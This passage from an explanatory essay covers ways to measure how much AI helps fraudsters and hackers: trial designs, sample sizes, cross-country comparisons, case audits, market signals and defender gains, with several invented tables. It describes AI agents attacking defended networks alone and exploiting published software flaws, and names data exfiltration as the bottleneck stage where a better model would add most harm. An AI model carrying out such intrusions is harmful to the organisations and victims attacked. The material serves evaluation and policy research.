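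Romero-Severson and colleagues also take the unusual step of basing the number of participants on how persistent an offender is. If a determined offender has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest testing at least 100 people with AI. The idea seems to be that such an offender will try about 100 times, so help that works once in 100 attempts is worth detecting. But if 1% of attempts with AI succeed, a trial with 100 participants has only a 63% chance of observing at least one success. It would need about 300 participants for a 95% chance.

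Another of their recommendations could bias a trial. They suggest making easy tasks like theirs harder by limiting the time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples, so that people without AI will struggle to work out what is wrong. This would prevent the control group from nearly always succeeding. But if researchers choose obstacles because they expect AI to help with them, they will find more uplift than offenders would get from AI in ordinary conditions.

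The two positions overlap. The guidelines also ask for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, and neither side wants a verdict of just "significant" or "not significant". They disagree mainly about whether a trial should aim for a precise estimate of AI's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues think it doesn't have to, because they believe nobody currently uses these studies to make a yes-or-no decision. Paskov and colleagues report that companies and governments increasingly use them to inform decisions about releasing models. A developer looking for the best place to add a safeguard may learn more from watching ten people closely, but a regulator who must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release needs an estimate of the effect, with an interval that reflects its real uncertainty.

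## How can real uplift be measured?

Trials can show that AI caused a change, but only among volunteers doing set tasks. Fraud statistics cover real victims, but researchers can't tell from them what caused the losses. Researchers therefore need several measures that are prone to different errors. If a trial, a comparison between countries and a sample of police cases all showed the same effect, a single mistake would be unlikely to explain all three results.

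### Trials with four groups

Most trials compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. Now that agents can carry out attacks themselves, a hacking trial needs four groups: people without AI, people with a chatbot, people with an agent, and the agent alone. Heiding and colleagues used a similar design to compare four kinds of phishing email. The group without AI should have everything else real offenders have, including ready-made tools.

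The invented results below come from a trial in which each group attacks a company network while a security team defends it.

| Stage completed | No AI | Chatbot | Person with agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets into the network | 40% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Takes control of it | 10% | 15% | 60% | 55% |
| Removes data before the defenders step in | 4% | 5% | 12% | 5% |

The chatbot helps people get in, but most of that advantage is gone by the last stage. The agent triples the rate of completed attacks. It does almost as well alone as with a person until the last stage, where a person's help still more than doubles its success. If that gap closed in a later trial, the user's skill would no longer limit who could carry out such an attack.

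Scoring by stage also shows where a better model would do the most harm. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly produce more successful attacks. In the table, people with agents take control of 60% of networks but get data out of only a fifth of those. A model that got data out of twice as many of the controlled networks would double the number of complete attacks, while one that always got into the network could increase that number by only about 11%.

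Sperisen and colleagues argue that hacking tests now need active defenders, because undefended practice systems are too easy for agents. They warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Researchers could reduce the second problem by having the same defenders face every group of attackers without knowing which group is attacking.

Researchers should also decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises. Say that 20% of people succeed without AI and a regulator would act on a rise of 10 percentage points. If AI really makes no difference, the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large, with a one-sided 5% test, is

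2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 198

The three groups of people would need about 600 participants in total, nearly four times as many as RAND's hacking trial had.

Few organisations could afford to repeat the full trial for every new model. But testing the agent alone is cheap, since RAND's retest cost less than $20. Researchers could run that test hundreds of times on each new model and repeat the full trial when the scores change noticeably. Each full trial would need a new group of people working without AI, because the baseline keeps changing.

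They would also need new tasks, since a model may have seen published solutions during training. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by testing agents on software whose flaws had no public solutions.

### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event gives some people more access to AI, or more help from it, than others. Language provides one. Few foreign fraudsters can write good Finnish or Hungarian, which should have given speakers of those languages some protection. Chatbots write both, so if translation matters, fraud should have grown faster in such countries than in English-speaking ones. These figures are invented:

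| | Losses before chatbots | Losses after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries once shielded by language | $10m | $18m | 80% |
| English-speaking countries | $100m | $130m | 30% |

The English-speaking countries show how much losses might have grown anyway, perhaps because more people bank online. The relative effect is 1.8 / 1.3, or about 1.38, so losses in the shielded countries are 38% higher than if they had grown at the same rate. At that rate they would have reached $13m, which leaves $5m to attribute to AI.

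Before they see the results, researchers have to choose whether to compare increases in losses as percentages or in dollars. Losses rose by $8m in the shielded countries and by $30m in the others, so someone who compared the dollar increases would conclude that AI had protected shielded countries such as Finland.

The 38% figure assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, losses in both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the growth rates matched in the years before chatbots. If losses in the shielded countries were already growing 8% a year faster, three more years of that would produce a gap of 26% and leave only about 10% to attribute to AI.

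They can also run the analysis as if chatbots had arrived two years earlier, which should show no effect. Or they can repeat the comparison for a crime where language hardly matters, such as the theft of bank cards from wallets. A gap there would suggest that something else had changed, such as how banks record fraud. Passing these tests makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. If the shielded countries introduced instant payments the year chatbots arrived, the earlier trends could all match and the estimate would still be wrong.

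The comparison also leaves out any help that AI gives fraudsters who target English speakers. If AI raised losses in English-speaking countries by 10%, those losses would have grown by only 18% without it, and AI's full effect in the shielded countries would be 52% instead of 38%.

Comparing two groups can miss most of a change that occurs in both. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones. A comparison of the two groups would capture only the 4-point difference between these increases and miss most of the 15-point rise in non-English-speaking countries.

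Offenders may also take years to start using a new tool. In April 2024, *ScamChatBot* (2024) had a chatbot pose as a victim with poor English and contact people running fake account-recovery services. Of 63 scammers, 45 continued in English even though they knew the victim had trouble with it. Sundriyal and colleagues found that fraudsters on Dread first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the community for attacking banks, and 27 months after it in the community for extracting money. Researchers should therefore look for a gradual divergence between countries as well as a sudden jump in late 2022.

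### Before and after, without a comparison

Hughes and colleagues cite *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025), a study that had no comparison group. Luu and Samuel examined weekly reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams on two public websites, up to October 2023. They fitted a trend to each series and tested for a change when ChatGPT was released. Reports of abusive addresses jumped by about 1.1 million a week, roughly 24% above the earlier trend. Scam reports jumped by about 720 a week, or 76%.

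Both jumps are statistically significant, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. The researchers chose the break date themselves, so a rise that began some months earlier or later could still look like a jump at ChatGPT's release. People may also have become more likely to report. Luu and Samuel checked that the price of bitcoin didn't explain the rise in scam reports. They point out that a control series, such as a crime that ChatGPT couldn't help with, can strengthen this kind of analysis, but their main models compare each series only with its own past.

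A simple before-and-after comparison can even get the direction of AI's effect wrong. Phishing fell suddenly after March 2023, and the industry group cited by Lukošiūtė and Swanda attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, so someone who knew only the two dates might conclude that a better model had reduced phishing. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) describes an increase that could be wrongly attributed to AI. Scam messages that try to start a conversation rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became popular, but cheap phishing kits were spreading at the same time.

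### A study with a control group

Mosk (2026) used a proper comparison group in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, although the study measures how AI helps defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave some large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Chinese firms couldn't take part because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models the previous September.

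Mosk counted the software flaws made public between October 2025 and September 2026 in the products of 13 organisations with access and 267 Chinese firms. The number rose by about 120% for the organisations with access, relative to the Chinese firms (95% confidence interval roughly 46% to 228%). When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

The test for parallel trends showed no significant divergence between the two groups before the launch, but the monthly estimates vary so much that it could have missed a modest trend. The estimated effect is still a near doubling when the organisations with access are allowed their own trend.

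Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which are more similar, the increase was only about 40%, and that estimate is less certain. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms might have gained access afterward. The comparison with Chinese firms also gives smaller effects for the first two months, 27% and 68%, so the results are more consistent than they appear from the headline figures.

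A ban can provide the same kind of comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to compare the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. This would be harder for fraud, because the ban applied to people in Italy, while those who defraud Italians may live anywhere. Offenders would also probably be willing to use software that hides their location.

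### A random sample of cases

A case audit would take a random sample of solved crimes, rather than the cases that happen to become public, and examine the phones and computers police seized to record whether the offender used AI and at which stage.

Investigators would then judge what the offender could have done without AI. They could look at the same person's earlier crimes, or at similar offenders who didn't use AI. Saved conversations would show whether the AI's advice worked and whether the offender already had another way to do the same task. Two people should judge each case separately and publish how often they agreed.

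An audit of 400 cases might find the following (the numbers are invented):

| Role of AI | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 280 | 70% |
| Used, but another tool would have done as well | 90 | 22.5% |
| Saved substantial time or money | 24 | 6% |
| Made a crime possible that the offender couldn't otherwise have committed | 6 | 1.5% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that criminals used AI in 30% of cases, although only six of the crimes (1.5%) depended on it. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.6% to 3.2%. The 24 cases in which AI saved time also matter, because those offenders may have used the time to commit more crimes.

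The main weakness of an audit is that it includes only offenders the police caught. If AI users were half as likely to get caught, and 30% of offenders in solved cases had used AI, then about 46% of all offenders would have used it. Offenders also delete conversations, and investigators who know a crime succeeded may find it hard to imagine it failing.

Researchers can use decoy victims to study some offenders whom police haven't caught. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system in which language models pose as victims and talk to real scammers. One scammer apparently pasted in a request for a chatbot to improve a sentence. Such slips show that some offenders use AI, but researchers can't use them to estimate how many do, because careful offenders won't make them.

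### Signs in the criminal market

Market data could show changes sooner than court cases. But a price is hard to interpret unless researchers also know how much offenders are buying. The price of a phishing kit could fall because AI makes kits cheaper to produce, or because customers now build their own with AI. Sales should rise in the first case and drop in the second.

The price gangs pay for bank accounts to receive stolen money may be more informative. If AI finds a gang more willing victims than its accounts can handle, the gang will pay more for accounts. A rising price would suggest that AI was finding more victims and that a shortage of accounts was limiting the fraud. If AI instead helped offenders open accounts with fake documents, the price should fall while the number of completed frauds rose. A crackdown by banks could also raise the price, so researchers should compare countries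 where banks changed their checks at different times.

One possible measure of hacking ability is the time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026, but notes that this doesn't prove AI was the cause.

Some of the fall may not be real, because the data end on 1 July 2026. A flaw published a year before then had been public for only 365 days, so an exploit that takes 771 days could not yet appear. If the medians group flaws by year of publication, exploitation will look faster in recent years than it is. Mosk avoided this by counting only attacks within a fixed period after publication, such as 90 days, on flaws that had been public for at least that long.

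The attack dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks. For 2,401 of them, the earliest evidence was the flaw's listing in a catalogue, which may have come years after the first attack. In 1,041 cases, the date fell on a day when someone had added a large batch of entries. In their first set of measurements, 40% of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates when someone published code for an attack.

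With better dates, researchers could compare the flaws that AI finds most easily with other flaws. According to Mosk, memory errors are the easiest to find because they make a program crash, so a model can check with little effort whether a suspected flaw is real. If attacks came sooner only for memory errors, AI would be a more plausible cause.

The average amount stolen per attempt combines the chance of success with the size of the loss. It can fall even when victims' total losses rise. If fraudsters made one million attempts and took $10 million one year, then made three million attempts and took $12 million the next, the average would fall from $10 to $4 while total losses rose by 20%. Calculating it requires records of failed attempts, and a better spam filter could change the number recorded even if offenders did nothing differently.

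A rise in first-time offenders would be the most direct sign that AI had brought new people into crime. But police records show only who was caught for the first time, and beginners are easier to catch. Comparing crimes would also help here. Suppose the share of first-time offenders rose from 40% to 60% among people arrested for hacking but stayed the same among people arrested for shoplifting. A general change in policing would not explain that difference well, though a new hacking unit might.

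### Opening the developers' records

AI companies can see what offenders ask for, and banks and police can see what victims lose, but hardly anyone can connect the two. Hughes and colleagues note that AI companies and security vendors publish reports on misuse but generally keep the data private. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity.

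To be useful, the records would have to cover a random sample of accounts, including some the company hadn't flagged as suspicious. Outside researchers could examine them under supervision, with users' names removed. They could search conversations for the web addresses and cryptocurrency wallets that appear in victims' complaints, which would show whether a chatbot's help had led to a theft.

Without such a sample, nobody can tell whether a rise in bans comes from more misuse or better detection. If there are 5,000 offenders each year and a company catches 20% of them one year and 40% the next, its bans double from 1,000 to 2,000. Researchers could check for this by running the old detector on the new conversations.

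Companies could also help identify cause and effect by introducing a new safeguard for a random half of accounts a few weeks before the rest. If fewer scams came from the protected half, the safeguard probably worked, unless those users had moved to another company's model. The delay would leave some people exposed to harm, so it would be hard to justify for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Offenders who run downloadable models on their own computers would not appear in the companies' records.

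### Asking victims the same questions every year

A yearly survey with the same questions each time would reach victims who don't report scams to anyone. Most victims can't tell whether a message came from AI, so the questions should mainly cover things people can observe, such as whether a caller sounded like a relative. They should also cover whether victims reported the scam, and to whom. The answers would give analysts the yearly reporting rate they need to interpret complaint figures.

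Such a survey would have to be large. In Gallup's survey, about 6% of adults had lost money to a scam and respondents mentioned AI in 12% of scams, which suggests that about 0.7% of adults had lost money to a scam they knew involved AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in that share, researchers would need to question roughly 11,000 people each year, about twice as many as Gallup did. Even if the questions stay the same, the number of victims who mention AI could fall while its use grows, because fewer victims will notice fake voices as the fakes improve.

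### Defenders' gains

AI can make offenders more capable without increasing the harm they do, if it helps defenders just as much. The table uses invented figures to show the share of attacks that succeed.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 8% |
| Attackers with AI | 50% | 20% |

Attackers succeed 2.5 times as often with AI, whichever defenders they face. But if both sides adopt it, the success rate stays at 20%, and crime figures will show no change. The average also would not show a large transfer of risk to small firms that couldn't afford AI, because attacks on them would succeed 50% of the time.

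Tests of AI agents suggest that neither attackers nor defenders always have the advantage. Heldt and colleagues had three agent systems try to exploit and repair the same 209 published flaws. The one using GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while the one using Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The third, using GPT-5.3-Codex, repaired slightly more than it exploited, but that difference could be due to chance. In the five environments with no public solutions, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three.

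A repair that stops one attack may not stop others. When Heldt and colleagues tried further attacks after the original one had failed, at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 cases (18%). This suggests that trials should let attackers try again after a repair. Some of these tests involved unfinished repairs, so the 18% isn't a failure rate for completed ones.

Mosk's study comes closer to measuring the balance in the real world. For the organisations with access, the share of published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share fell because these organisations published many more flaws that attackers weren't using, not because fewer flaws were attacked. Of the flaws they published each month, about 6.5 came under attack within three months, both before and after the launch.

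Mosk can rule out a doubling of the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate change in either direction. The benefit to defenders may also take time to appear. Finding a flaw protects a customer only after the company has fixed it and the customer has installed the update, which Mosk couldn't observe. Within a month, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and had not yet made most of them public, so the limit may now be how fast they can fix flaws.

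### Matching patterns to conclusions

By tracking several measures, researchers could look for patterns that separate one explanation from another. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline but the risks are growing* reports that account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of someone's existing account, affected 18% more victims while total losses fell slightly. The average loss per victim therefore fell by at least 15%. Offenders may have been reaching more people for less money each, or banks may have been stopping them sooner. The article also quotes an expert who warns that scammers are increasingly stealing information to use in later frauds. If so, some of the losses have yet to appear.

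| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could explain it | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts, flat losses | AI adds volume, but a later stage limits completed crimes | Better defences are hiding real uplift, or the losses will come later | Records of blocked attempts and the price of receiving accounts |
| More losses per attempt | AI makes attempts more persuasive or better aimed | Offenders chose richer victims, or filters removed weak attempts from the count | Trials scored by stage and comparisons between countries |
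| More first-time offenders | AI supplies skill or confidence that beginners lacked | Police caught more beginners, or rented tools became cheaper | Case audits and trials of novices with agents |
| New types of crime | AI has removed a barrier that stopped everyone | An old crime has a new name, or another technology made it possible | Case audits that ask whether anyone could have done it before |
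| Flat attempts, flat losses | AI has made little difference | Attackers and defenders have gained equally | Trials that give AI to each side separately and to both |
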